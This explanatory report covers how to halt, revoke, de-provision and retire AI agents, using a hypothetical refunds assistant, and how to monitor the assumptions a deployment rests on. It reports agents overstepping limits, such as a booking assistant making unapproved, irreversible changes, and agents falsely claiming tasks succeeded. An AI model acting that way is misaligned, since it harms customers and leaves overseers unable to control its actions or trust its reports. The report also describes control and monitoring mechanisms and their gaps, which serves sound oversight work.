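# Shutting Down and Retiring AI Assistants When Their Operating Assumptions Fail

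## What has to end when an AI assistant is shut down

An AI assistant is a system built around a language model. It includes the software that runs the model, tools it can call, credentials for those tools, and usually memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. An assistant that acts through its tools, for instance by sending mail or moving money, is also called an agent. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the service, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the assistant to work and is responsible for its use.

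Deployers approve an assistant based on conditions that are true at the time, such as that the model version has passed the tests and that a particular manager is responsible for it. These conditions are the assistant's operating assumptions, and the decision to deploy it is justified only while they hold. When one fails, someone has to decide whether to restrict the assistant, pause it or shut it down permanently. Carrying out that decision is harder than it sounds because an assistant has several parts that must be shut off separately.

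### The refunds assistant

A hypothetical online retailer uses an assistant that reads customer mail, decides whether complaints qualify for refunds, and pays refunds of up to $200 without asking anyone. The assistant has a mail token, which lets it read and send messages, and a payment key, which lets it move money. It passes order look-ups to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts and instructs. Its memory contains notes on past refund policies. A scheduled job starts the assistant every night to clear the mail that came in after hours.

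The retailer approved all this on four assumptions: the refund policy would stay the one the assistant was tested against, the provider would keep serving the same model version, the payment company's interface would behave as it did in testing, and a named manager in customer service would own the assistant. Any of these can fail without anything visibly breaking. For example, the policy can change while the assistant keeps paying refunds under the old rules, or the manager can take another job.

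### What survives when the process dies

Suppose the manager sees refunds going wrong and closes the chat window, or asks an engineer to kill the process. What has actually stopped?

Closing an assistant's window may not stop its work, which may be running elsewhere. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers scheduled tasks for its coding agent that run on the company's servers and keep working when the user's laptop is closed. A timer, a call from another program, or an event in a code repository can start such a task, and one task can have all three triggers.

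Killing the process does more, but not much more.

| Part | In the refunds assistant | After someone kills the process |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model that the provider hosts | Unaffected |
| Harness | The software that feeds mail to the model and runs its tool calls | Stops, unless recovery software starts a new copy |
| Tools | The mail service and the payment interface | Still accept calls |
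| Credentials | The mail token and the payment key | Still valid |
| Memory | Notes on past refund policies | Still in the store |
| Sub-agent | Looks up orders | May still be running |
| Scheduled job | Starts the assistant each night | Fires tonight |
| Owner | The customer-service manager | Still responsible |

Even the harness may come back after it is killed, because reliable systems are designed to recover from crashes. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an Anthropic engineering post about the company's hosted agent service, separates the session (a running log of everything that happened), the harness, and the sandbox (an enclosed environment where the model runs code and edits files). All three used to share one container, so the session was lost when the container failed. In the newer design, the log sits outside the harness. If a harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from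 the last event. This improves reliability but makes killing the process a less dependable way to stop an assistant, since recovery software may treat a killed harness like a crashed one unless someone has recorded that the stop was deliberate.

The same design keeps many of the credentials in a vault outside the sandbox, and a proxy fetches them when the agent calls an outside service. This means a model taken over by malicious text can't read those credentials, but also that they remain valid after the sandbox is destroyed.

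According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, deleting a session permanently removes its record, its events, its sandbox and the files it produced. Deletion doesn't remove memory stores, credential vaults or the agent's definition, which are independent resources. If the retailer deleted the refunds assistant's session, it would lose the log that an investigator needs, and the next session could still use the payment key.

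A session on this platform can show as idle while a longer workflow run is still open, and interrupting the session doesn't end that run. Anthropic advises the deployer to send a message asking the agent to stop its runs, which works only if the agent complies, or else to wait until they finish before archiving or deleting the session.

Sub-agents add to what has to be shut down. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how such systems get and use permission to act, points out that sub-agents may have their own memories and credentials. Stopping the parent agent therefore doesn't show that its sub-agents have stopped.

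### Six words for stopping

People say "shut down" for at least six different acts.

A pause is a temporary stop after which the operator expects the same run to resume. A halt ends the assistant's current runs and prevents new ones until someone decides otherwise. Revocation makes a credential or a grant of authority invalid, whatever the software is doing. De-provisioning removes the assistant's identity and all its entitlements. Deletion erases an object, such as a session, a memory record or an identity, and the term is vague unless the object is specified. Retirement is the permanent end of the assistant, including its identity, access, memory and duties.

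These do not always end together. If the retailer only revokes the payment key, the assistant can still write to customers and promise them refunds. Losing access can also merely pause an assistant. When the connection between one of Anthropic's scheduled tasks and the code host GitHub is missing or expired, the task skips its runs for up to 72 hours. If the user reconnects the account in that time, perhaps for an unrelated reason, the task resumes automatically. Otherwise, it switches off after 72 hours and stays off until the user turns it back on.

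*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity. The difference matters most after a break-in. If someone only revokes a compromised agent's access, the agent may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other services, which South calls a "dormant but persistent threat". South proposes deleting the identity from the company's central directory, then signaling every connected service to remove the agent from its access lists. Whatever the agent owned is also transferred to someone else or shut down.

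It also helps to keep an agent's identity separate from any running copy of it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed reference architecture, separates them so that an agent can restart or move to another machine without losing its authority or its audit trail. The drawback is that ending a copy leaves the identity intact. The proposal lists pausing, revoking and terminating as distinct transitions, and it requires termination to leave behind a final state and evidence, which deleting the process would not do.

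### Suspending an identity and deleting its record

Surapani and colleagues give an agent's identity four possible states: registered, active, suspended and retired. A registered agent has an entry in the organisation's records that lists its identifier, owner, permitted tools, model, memory stores and any right to create sub-agents. An active agent can get credentials and use them. A suspended agent can't, but it may return to service, whereas a retired agent won't.

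The four states do not include "deleted" because they are meant to stop people from treating revocation as deletion. This preserves the audit record, so nobody can later deny what happened. Suppose the retailer's accountants find in March that the assistant paid some refunds twice in January. If the retailer erased the identity record in February, the accountants can't trace the identifier in the payment log to an owner, a model version or a list of permissions. If the retailer suspended the identity instead, they can. The drawback of suspension is that a single action undoes it. That is useful when an investigation clears the assistant, but it also lets a hurried colleague reactivate the assistant just to get the refunds queue moving again.

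Microsoft builds the same distinction into Entra, its identity service. Disabling an agent identity stops it from authenticating but leaves every object in place, which suits an investigation or a gradual wind-down. Deletion is for permanent retirement, though an administrator can reverse it for 30 days. When an administrator deletes a blueprint, the template for a family of agent identities, a background task deletes the child identities later, possibly after hours or days. Once that task has run, restoring the blueprint doesn't restore the child identities, and someone has to restore each one individually.

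Experts disagree about how much should remain. South wants the agent and all its entitlements irrevocably purged. Practitioners in IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* also disagree. Will Pocknell of the technology firm Insight describes removing almost every trace of the agent, while Guy Bourgault of the services firm Concentrix would deactivate it without fully removing it and archive its prompts and knowledge articles in case the company needs it back. Considering what each remaining part can do resolves most of this disagreement. Anything that can authenticate or authorise must be removed. A record of what the agent was and did can't take actions such as issuing a refund, and there is good reason to keep it. Memory full of customers' details is a harder case, because merely keeping it can cause harm.

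Revocation is also needed outside emergencies. Surapani and colleagues list eight triggers for it, four of which are security problems, such as a leaked credential or poisoned memory. The other four are ordinary events: a task finishes, someone cancels a workflow, a tool becomes unavailable, or the prompt or model changes. When the prompt or model changes, one of the retailer's four assumptions fails.

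### Who can stop what

No single party can stop every part of the refunds assistant. A customer can end only their own conversation with it. An employee who uses an assistant can often stop their own work but not a colleague's. Anthropic's scheduled tasks, for example, belong to an individual account. The person who made a task can pause it, which keeps its configuration, or delete it. An Owner of the organisation's account can switch scheduled tasks off, but only for all members at once. If the refunds manager had set up the nightly job under their own account and then left, the retailer might have to either let it run or stop everyone's scheduled tasks.

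The deployer has the widest control. It can halt the harness, remove tools, clear the memory and reassign the work, provided that its staff know how. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of the law on interrupting AI agents, notes that Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 explicitly requires the people who oversee a system to know this. But the deployer can't cancel a payment that has already gone through on another company's service.

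Services that issue or accept an assistant's credentials can stop only the actions that need those credentials, but they can do so even when the assistant's own software is misbehaving. If the payment company refuses the key, refunds stop even if the harness is stuck in a loop. For Microsoft's identity service, *Disable agent identities in your tenant* (a tenant is one organisation's share of the service) explains how an administrator can disable one agent, disable a blueprint, or block tokens for every agent identity in the organisation. Microsoft warns that agents already at work may begin to fail, sometimes quietly, and recommends trying the block in a report-only mode first. The organisation-wide block would also miss some older agents, which exist in the directory as ordinary applications without agent identities.

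Surapani and colleagues describe five layers of authority, from the user through the deployer, the main agent and its sub-agents to the tools. The model provider isn't among them, yet it can stop the assistant from outside, on its own timetable. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired. Requests to a retired model fail. The company gave notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026, and withdrew the model on November 30. A retailer's refunds assistant built on that model would have stopped answering mail that day. If its harness had switched automatically to a replacement, the assistant would have kept paying refunds with a model the retailer had never tested, which seems worse.

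Anthropic calls such a model "retired", but this is a different sense of the word, because retiring a model ends only one part of an assistant. The retailer's payment key and memory store still exist afterwards, and its unanswered customers still need replies.

Providers can remove the service that runs an assistant, as well as the model. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* records that on August 26, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service that had run other companies' assistants and stored their conversations. The call that fetched those conversations no longer works, so a deployer can carry over only the messages it had saved. The guide suggests moving each assistant's configuration into a new kind of object called a prompt, but adds that OpenAI is phasing out prompts too.

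### The order of the steps

Retiring the refunds assistant therefore takes several steps by several parties, and the order matters. First, someone has to notice that an assumption has failed and choose a proportionate response. The deployer then normally stops the work in progress before withdrawing access, because cutting off the payment key halfway through a refund could leave the retailer unsure whether the customer got the money. If the key has been stolen, the deployer would withdraw access first. The next step is to check for carriers, meaning anything that can keep authority in force after the assistant stops, such as the nightly job or a message in a queue. The memory is removed after that check, because it may help show where the carriers are.

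The handover finishes last, but it has to start before the assistant stops, because the retailer's customers will keep writing in that day and someone has to read their messages. In IT Brew's article, Bourgault recommends auditing an agent's previous 60 days of activity before decommissioning it and finding out who will be affected by its absence. This is one practitioner's advice, not a measured result.

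## Writing down the operating assumptions and noticing when they fail

The retailer can act on a failed assumption only after someone notices the failure, and its four assumptions are worded too loosely to check. One is that the payment company's interface will behave as it did in testing. An engineer checking this today wouldn't know which behaviour to look at, or how large a difference matters. The retailer can make the assumption checkable by rewriting it so that an observation could contradict it. For example, the new assumption could be that whenever the assistant reports a refund, the same refund appears in the payment company's ledger within ten minutes (an illustrative figure).

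In *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on the security of AI agents, Dykstra (2026) recommends keeping assumptions as separate records, each attached to the claim that depends on it. Dykstra also requires an owner for each set of assumptions. The reason given is that unwritten assumptions make an organisation appear to understand its own system better than it does.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

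*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for writing down such conditions. The paper is a working draft circulated for comment in September 2026, so the form is not an adopted standard. Hsu and colleagues wrote it for financial institutions, but they think it could work elsewhere if experts in each field redefined the operating conditions.

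An Agent Reliability Profile makes one claim, that the agent in one deployment functions reliably within a stated operating boundary. The deployment, written D, includes the model version, harness, tools, credentials, hosting environment, accountable owner and the time at which this configuration was in force. A product with a read-only test credential and the same product with a production credential are therefore two deployments.

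The operating boundary, which the draft calls the scope, has five components:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the refunds assistant |
|---|---|---|
| T | Autonomy tier: how much the agent does without a person, and who or what takes over when it can't continue | T4, the highest, if software blocks refunds above $200 |
| O | Operational design domain: the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure | Emailed refund complaints from the retailer's own customers |
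| A⁺ | Permitted classes of action | Reading mail and orders, writing to customers, moving funds, starting a sub-agent |
| A⁻ | Prohibited classes of action | Changing access rights, filing reports with regulators |
| C | Control envelope: the layers of containment around the agent | The $200 cap, a log of every tool call, a tested way to interrupt a run |

The tiers run from T0, where the agent can't act, to T4, where it acts without approval at the time and software blocks anything outside its limits. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. Hsu and colleagues assign the tier based on evidence of what happens in practice. A deployment configured as T2 counts as T3 if the approval log shows people accepting everything by reflex. The refunds assistant would not qualify for T4 if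 its $200 limit were only an instruction to the model, because nothing would block a larger refund. A deployment with no stated limits or fallback gets the status U, for unprofiled.

The draft sorts actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo. Reading a record has no side effects, while moving funds is irreversible. A profile's claim about actions fails if the agent's credentials permit any action outside A⁺, even one the agent has never taken. This is useful because an engineer can check credentials without waiting for an accident.

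The issued profile adds the support for the claim and the conditions under which it lapses:

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E is the evidence, with each entry marked as coming from a measurement, the running configuration, a document or a named person's word, or as having no support. F is the set of floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere can't offset. For example, if one floor were that the refunds assistant never attempts a refund above its limit, a single attempt at $900 (an illustrative amount) would block the profile. V is the validity function, which gives how long the claim lasts and the events that end it early. I identifies the issuer, the deployment, the method and the version of the form, and includes the signatures.

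A profile's usefulness depends on E. At the lowest of the draft's three assurance levels, software compiles the profile from the institution's own documents and settings, and a named owner signs it without any testing. At the middle level, the institution tests its own agent, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs the tests. A profile at the lowest level is still a decent inventory entry, but it records what the retailer believes about its assistant and gives little evidence of how the assistant behaves.

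### Which changes void a profile

Hsu and colleagues give two worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts alerts about financial crime. Each profile lasts one month at most and ends sooner if something material changes. The machine-readable invalidation list names the changes that count. These ordinarily void a profile:

- the agent moves into a new operational design domain
- it gains a class of action with worse consequences
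- someone removes a critical control
- its access or its owner changes
- new paths of delegation open between agents
- the model or harness changes in a way that can alter tested behaviour

The list should also mark which changes need only partial retesting and which are cosmetic. The draft gives no examples of changes that need partial retesting, and it lists where to draw the line between full and limited retesting as an open research question.

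The question is hard because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. One new sentence in the refunds assistant's instructions might change nothing, or it might change which complaints the assistant accepts. Part of the answer is in the draft's discussion of platforms on which a company builds many agents. Such a platform must track which components each profile depends on, so that an update voids only the profiles that depend on the updated component. The retailer could do the same with its tests. If it replaced the order look-up tool, it would rerun only the tests that involve an order. If the model changed, it would still have to rerun every test, since they all depend on the model.

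Voiding a profile removes the justification for running the agent but doesn't by itself stop it. The deployment goes back for a new decision, which may be to narrow, pause, halt or retire the assistant. In the draft's example of a bank's payments agent, the vendor ships a new model version, the change matches an item on the invalidation list, and the bank's governance committee sees the suspended profile the same day.

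A footnote in the draft suggests that a profile should instead lapse automatically every N days unless someone re-asserts or revalidates it. This looks like the better rule for a small organisation. Under the ordinary rule, if nobody reports a change, the profile stays in force until its window closes. A short automatic lapse limits the damage when people forget to report a change, but it creates regular work for the owner, who may start renewing the profile without checking it.

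### A safe state prepared in advance

The idea of an operational design domain comes from automated driving, where engineers approve a vehicle for particular conditions, such as certain roads and weather, and claim nothing about its safety elsewhere. They also prepare a safe state, called the minimal risk condition, for when the vehicle leaves its domain or can't continue. For example, the vehicle might pull over and stop.

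The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas to agents built on language models. It defines the operational design domain as a certified subset W_ODD ⊆ W, where W is the set of all states of the world that an agent could reach. The guarantees derived for the agent no longer apply outside that subset, however capable the agent is. Bensalem and colleagues add authorisation rules and social constraints such as privacy to the physical conditions familiar from driving. These additions matter for software like the refunds assistant, which can leave its domain without anything physical changing.

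Some changes call for a response even while the agent is still within its domain. Bensalem and colleagues give the agent an autonomy envelope (L, Π, H), where L is the level of autonomy, Π the permitted actions and tools, and H the longest stretch of work before a checkpoint. The envelope shrinks as conditions worsen. In their example, a care robot must visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit. A corridor is badly lit but still within the domain, so the robot may use it if it stays below a speed limit.

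*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics, points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or bearing a load, and that the right response depends on the task. Stopping the refunds assistant halfway through a payment poses a similar problem. Its minimal risk condition might be to start no new refunds, keep receiving mail, and put every message in a queue that staff read. The retailer has to build and test that queue beforehand.

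The comparison with driving is imperfect because a car can sense rain, but the refunds assistant has no way to detect that a manager has resigned. Hsu and colleagues want tests of "boundary detection", the agent's ability to recognise that it has left its domain and stop. That ability helps when a customer makes a strange request. Other failures don't show up in the mail the assistant reads, so something outside the assistant has to watch for them.

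### How assumptions fail

Where to watch depends on what changed. Sometimes the assistant itself changes because the provider updates the model, an engineer edits the instructions, or the memory fills with notes on outdated policies. Most of these changes leave a version number or log entry that software can compare with the approved one.

Changes in the assistant's surroundings are harder to notice, because the people who make them may not know that the assistant exists. A marketing team that extends the refund period for the holidays has no reason to tell the engineers. The payment company may change its interface for thousands of customers at once.

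Permissions and legal grounds can change while the software and its surroundings stay the same. An administrator might raise the limit on the payment key, which software can check. A new rule might also require a person to review certain refusals, and a lawyer would have to read that rule.

An owner's departure causes harm only later, when an alarm goes to a mailbox nobody reads. The staff directory is the best place to detect the departure, but monitoring tools for AI systems may never check it.

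Evidence can also go out of date without any known change. Tests from last winter covered last winter's complaints, and the chance that something relevant has changed without being recorded grows each month. Since there is no known change to prompt a recheck, only a date can trigger one. Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) mapped 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, and found that 105 were mainly about behaviour but only 14 were mainly about whether validity lasts over time. These counts don't measure the papers' quality.

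### What a monitor must specify

A monitor is an ongoing process for checking an assumption, and it need not be fully automated. Its specification has six parts: the assumption, the signal used to check it, the threshold that counts as a failure, the response, the deadline for that response, and the person responsible.

Organisations often lack several of these. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. Participants were unsure what to monitor, asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and didn't know what the plan was once a monitor found an anomaly. Without a planned response, an alarm doesn't protect anyone. These are reported difficulties rather than measured failure rates.

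Some thresholds are exact, such as whether the model version matches the approved one. Others are statistical, such as an unusual rise in the share of complaints that the assistant accepts, and these produce false alarms. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposed framework for detecting drift in agents, sets the threshold according to how many false alarms are acceptable. For illustration, if the retailer checks the acceptance rate every hour and tolerates a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it should expect about seven false alarms a month. If each one stopped the assistant, staff would soon switch the monitor off. The framework therefore sends a first alarm to a person for review and isolates the agent only when the deviation is very large or persists. It also warns against comparing samples of different sizes, which in its example produced false alarms about 90% of the time.

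The deadline depends on what the assistant can do before anyone responds. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, says the strength of monitoring should depend on the stakes of the agent's actions, how reversible they are, and the abilities the agent's design gives it. It lists financial transactions and sent messages as irreversible, and the refunds assistant does both all day. The report also acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

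The retailer might write its list as follows, though all thresholds and deadlines are illustrative. The first four rows restate the assumptions on which the retailer approved the assistant, and the last three are conditions it had relied on without writing them down.

| Assumption | What could change | Signal | Threshold | Response and deadline | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refund policy is the one in the tests | Surroundings | Policy version, read before each refund | Any difference | Stop new refunds at once | Customer-service manager |
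| The provider serves the tested model version | Assistant | Model identifier in each reply | Any difference | Stop new refunds at once | Lead engineer |
| The payment interface works as in testing | Surroundings | Assistant's reported refunds against the payment ledger | One refund missing after 10 minutes | Stop new refunds within 5 minutes | Payments engineer |
| The named manager owns the assistant | Owner | Staff directory and a monthly confirmation | Role changed or confirmation missing | Appoint a new owner within one working day, or stop refunds | Head of customer service |
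| The payment key can't pay more than $200 | Permissions | Limit set at the payment company | Any limit above $200 | Stop new refunds at once | Security lead |
| The law allows the assistant to decide refunds | Legal basis | Lawyer's review of new rules | Any unresolved doubt | Decide within five working days | Company lawyer |
| The test results are recent | Evidence | Date of the last full test | 30 days | Retest, or pass refunds to staff on day 31 | Lead engineer |

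The manager isn't responsible for the row about the manager. Someone who has left can't report having left.

A list like this can become outdated, so the retailer should test it. Dykstra proposes measuring invalidation latency, the time a system takes to detect that an earlier understanding no longer applies. Auditors make a change, such as altering a tool permission or removing a data feed, and check whether the system identifies the affected claims and narrows the agent's authority. The retailer could raise the limit on a test key to $300 and measure how long the security lead takes to hear about it.

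### Holds, violated and unknown

If the feed from the payment ledger breaks, the monitor that checks for missing refunds receives no data and raises no alarm. If it can show the assumption only as "holds" or "violated", it will probably keep showing "holds".

Monitors do sometimes fail without any visible sign. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports two such faults in detectors meant to detect drift in conversations with language models. One standard detector never raised an alarm because the researchers' implementation omitted a variance term. Another couldn't raise one before turn 40 of a conversation, although the first scheduled change came at turn 34. A company that had installed these detectors could easily have taken the lack of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong.

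A monitor therefore needs to be able to report "unknown" as well as "holds" and "violated". "Holds" should require recent, positive evidence from a monitor that someone has seen raise an alarm when it should. "Violated" requires evidence that the condition has failed. Everything else is "unknown", including cases where a reading is late, a feed is broken or nobody has checked the condition. Dykstra proposes a similar scheme, which keeps a register of unknowns, each with an owner and a possible consequence, and narrows an agent's authority as the evidence weakens.

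Bensalem and colleagues prefer a binary verdict on whether the agent is inside its domain, because it keeps the audit trail clear. They deal with uncertainty at an earlier stage. This is compatible with recording "unknown". The refunds assistant either pays a refund or doesn't, so the retailer must decide beforehand what "unknown" means for each action. For example, it might let the assistant look up an order but not pay a refund when the ledger feed is down. The record should still show "unknown", because a broken feed and a broken payment interface need different repairs.

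This caution reduces availability. If seven monitors each return "unknown" 1% of the time, independently, at least one does so about 7% of the time (illustrative figures). A retailer that stopped all refunds whenever any monitor returned "unknown" would stop them for more than an hour and a half a day on average. Grace periods prevent much of this downtime. The retailer can tolerate a day of not knowing whether the manager still works there, but it needs to know sooner than that whether refunds are reaching customers.

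### Failures between checks

A periodic check shows only whether a condition holds at that moment. If the retailer compares policy versions every night at 2 a.m. and the policy changes at 9 a.m., the assistant works under the old rules for 17 hours. At 20 refunds an hour, that is 340 refunds (illustrative figures). In general, if checks run every Δ hours and the response takes r hours, a failure can last up to Δ + r hours.

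Periodic checks can miss short failures. If checks are Δ hours apart, a fault that begins at a random time and lasts d hours, with d smaller than Δ, falls entirely between two checks with probability 1 − d/Δ. A daily check would miss a one-hour fault 23 times out of 24. More frequent checks miss fewer of these faults but can still miss some. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that published the report by Rao and colleagues, lists how often to monitor as an open question.

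*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026), a study of several language models that answer questions as a council, compared the models' patterns of error in two batches of questions with known answers. Chance alone produced a drift score of 0.033. The score rose to 0.074 when changed behaviour filled a fifth of the later batch. When it filled a tenth, the score was 0.036, which is hard to tell from chance. A check can therefore miss a change that began shortly before it.

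For an irreversible action, the remedy is to check the assumption immediately before acting. The first row of the retailer's list requires reading the policy version before each refund. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, builds a formal model on the same principle, in which a component changes state only after the conditions governing that change are satisfied. The policy could still change in the second between the check and the payment. The method also doesn't work for the legal basis or the owner, because no program can look up a lawyer's opinion that doesn't exist yet. For those assumptions, the retailer has to rely on expiry dates.

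Gopinath adds that revising a specification can't erase an earlier violation. If the retailer notices the policy change at 2 a.m. and updates the assistant, its future decisions will be right, but someone still has to find the 340 refunds it decided under the old rules.

### How well detection works

Drift detection has rarely been measured directly on agents in live service, and most available figures come from benchmarks and simulations. The results for conversations are discouraging. One part of *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* set alarm thresholds on 2,000 shuffled sequences for a 5% false-alarm rate and checked them on 2,000 others. The best detector caught 6.7% of real changes, barely better than its false-alarm rate. In a second part, the stable conversations meant to serve as a baseline deteriorated on their own. For one measure, most settings never met the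 false-alarm target, and the other measures caught at most 11% of changes within 33 turns.

*Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for agents in production, scores far better, with an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But that figure comes from a synthetic test set, and the paper warns that real prompts may differ. *Agent Drift* (2026) found that detectable drift appears after a median of 73 interactions. This figure calls for equal caution because it comes from a simulation with 847 workflows, so it reflects the simulation's assumptions as much as how agents behave.

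The study closest to the refunds assistant's case, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), examines a different symptom called false success, in which an agent reports a task as complete although the database shows otherwise. For example, a customer might be told that a refund is on its way when no refund exists. False success can happen while every assumption holds, but it might also be the first sign that the payment interface has changed.

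Advani analyzed 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight models or model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The tasks covered airlines, telecoms and retail, and a program checked the database at the end of each run. Of 4,029 retail runs, 895 failed, and 47% of those failures, or about one retail run in ten, were false successes.

Advani then compared two ways of catching false successes. In one, a language model read the run and judged whether the agent had completed the task. The other used a simple statistical classifier based on word frequencies. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, no judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification, while the classifier reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. The judges tended to take confident closing language as a sign of success, but false successes contain that language too.

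Advani's headline comparison overstates the classifier's advantage because the two methods were tested on sets with different shares of false successes. When each method flags 10% of runs for human review, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. Half of the classifier's flags are false alarms. The share of false successes in a test set equals the flag rate times the share of flags that are correct, divided by the share of false successes found. Advani's figures imply about 7% for the classifier's test set and about 45% for the judge's. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs could find only 22% of them. The scores of 0.83 and 0.65 are a better guide because they don't depend on this share, and they still favour the classifier, though by a smaller margin.

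The classifier has operating assumptions too. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. It scored 0.73 when trained on runs by models from 2024 and tested on runs by newer ones. A retailer whose provider replaces the model may therefore become worse at detecting failures just when it most needs to detect them. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind, the score in a new domain rose back to between 0.79 and 0.83, but someone has to collect and label those examples.

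Telecoms was the exception among the simulated services. False successes made up only 3% of its failures, and the simulated customer could check independently whether the fix had worked. Advani treats the link between the two as a hypothesis, since it rests on one domain and 15 cases. For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends checking the agent's claims directly against the state of the system it acts on. The retailer's comparison with the payment ledger is a check of this kind, and it needs no classifier.

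## Choosing between narrowing, pausing, halting and retiring

Suppose the payment ledger shows that a refund the assistant reported an hour ago never went through. According to the retailer's list, the payments engineer should stop new refunds, but someone still has to decide what to do with the rest of the assistant. They could narrow it, removing some of its permissions while it keeps working with the others, or they could pause, halt or retire it.

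| Response | In the refunds assistant | When it fits | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Reads mail and drafts refunds, which staff check and pay | The failure affects only some actions | The owner restores the permissions |
| Pause | Every run waits where it is | Someone can probably find the cause within hours | The runs resume, or a time limit turns the pause into a halt |
| Halt | Current runs end and no new ones start | The runs themselves may be faulty, or nobody knows how long the repair will take | The owner redeploys the assistant or retires it |
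| Retire | Its identity, access, memory and duties all end | Nobody can restore the assumption, or doing so costs more than the assistant is worth | It is permanent |

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a framework for governing AI agents, orders similar responses by severity, from slowing down individual tool calls to pausing the agent, isolating it from sensitive resources and, in critical cases, using an irreversible kill switch. It also calls for a guaranteed limit on how long each agent takes to stop. In one example, a hospital's assistant that tries to open a record without the patient's consent must stop within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. These figures are targets, since the paper includes a plan for testing the framework but no results.

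### What the choice depends on

Khan and colleagues match the response to the severity of the problem. Severity matters, but so do five more specific considerations.

The choice depends partly on whether anyone can undo the harm. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, cited a news report about an AI assistant that had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system. The assistant booked classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it couldn't reverse the removal. Pausing it afterwards would not have restored the customer's place. When an action is this hard to undo, the deployer should withdraw the permission early, even on weak evidence. The missing refund is less urgent because the retailer can pay it tomorrow. An overpayment is worse because getting the money back depends on the customer.

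The assistant's speed matters because narrowing often means a person approves each action. At 20 refunds an hour, an employee who needs three minutes per refund can just keep up (illustrative figures). At 200 an hour, the employee would have to approve refunds without reading them, so the retailer would have to slow the assistant to the employee's pace or pause it.

The retailer should also ask whether it can restore the failed assumption. A payment interface that is down will probably come back, so a pause is enough. If the provider has withdrawn the tested model for good, waiting won't help, so the retailer has to test a replacement or retire the assistant.

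A fault may also be shared with other systems. A broken order look-up tool might affect only the refunds assistant, but a fault in the model could affect every assistant built on it, including one used as the fallback. A shared fault therefore calls for a wider stop and a fallback that doesn't depend on the faulty part.

Finally, stopping can be dangerous. Pausing the refunds assistant mostly causes delay, but suddenly halting an assistant that sorts patients' messages by urgency could leave an emergency unread. Its deployer should have staff take over the messages before stopping it, which may mean keeping a narrowed but imperfect assistant running for a few minutes.

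### Authority that follows the evidence

A deployer can settle some of these choices in advance. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a system that continually updates an agent's permissions based on the evidence that currently supports its use.

The process starts with a ceiling, A, which is the most the agent may ever do. The person or organisation that authorises the agent sets it, and the agent can't raise it. The system then selects the evidence that counts at time t:

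E\*ₜ = {e ∈ Eₜ : Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)}

Eₜ is all the available evidence, and Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence must be valid and applicable. A genuine, up-to-date test report on last month's model is valid, but it stops being applicable when the provider replaces the model.

The evidence that passes both checks supports a set of claims, Cₜ, such as "this assistant applies the refund policy correctly". A policy, P, then determines how much authority those claims justify:

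A_eff(t) = F(A, Xₜ, E\*ₜ, Cₜ, P), where A_eff(t) ⪯ A

A_eff(t) is the agent's effective authority, or what it may do now. The symbol ⪯ means that this authority is no more permissive than the ceiling in any respect. If the refunds assistant's model changed, the claim about the refund policy would lose its support. The retailer's policy could then reduce the assistant's authority from paying refunds of up to $200 to drafting them for staff, without anyone having to edit the policy or notice a bad refund first.

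Each time the effective authority changes, the system adds one to a counter called the epoch, so that it can detect delayed actions approved under earlier authority. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. Software that checked only for approval would still execute the order, but if it also compares the epochs, it rejects the order and the agent has to request approval again under the new limit. The drawback is that a change to one permission also invalidates unrelated pending actions, because one epoch covers all of an agent's authority.

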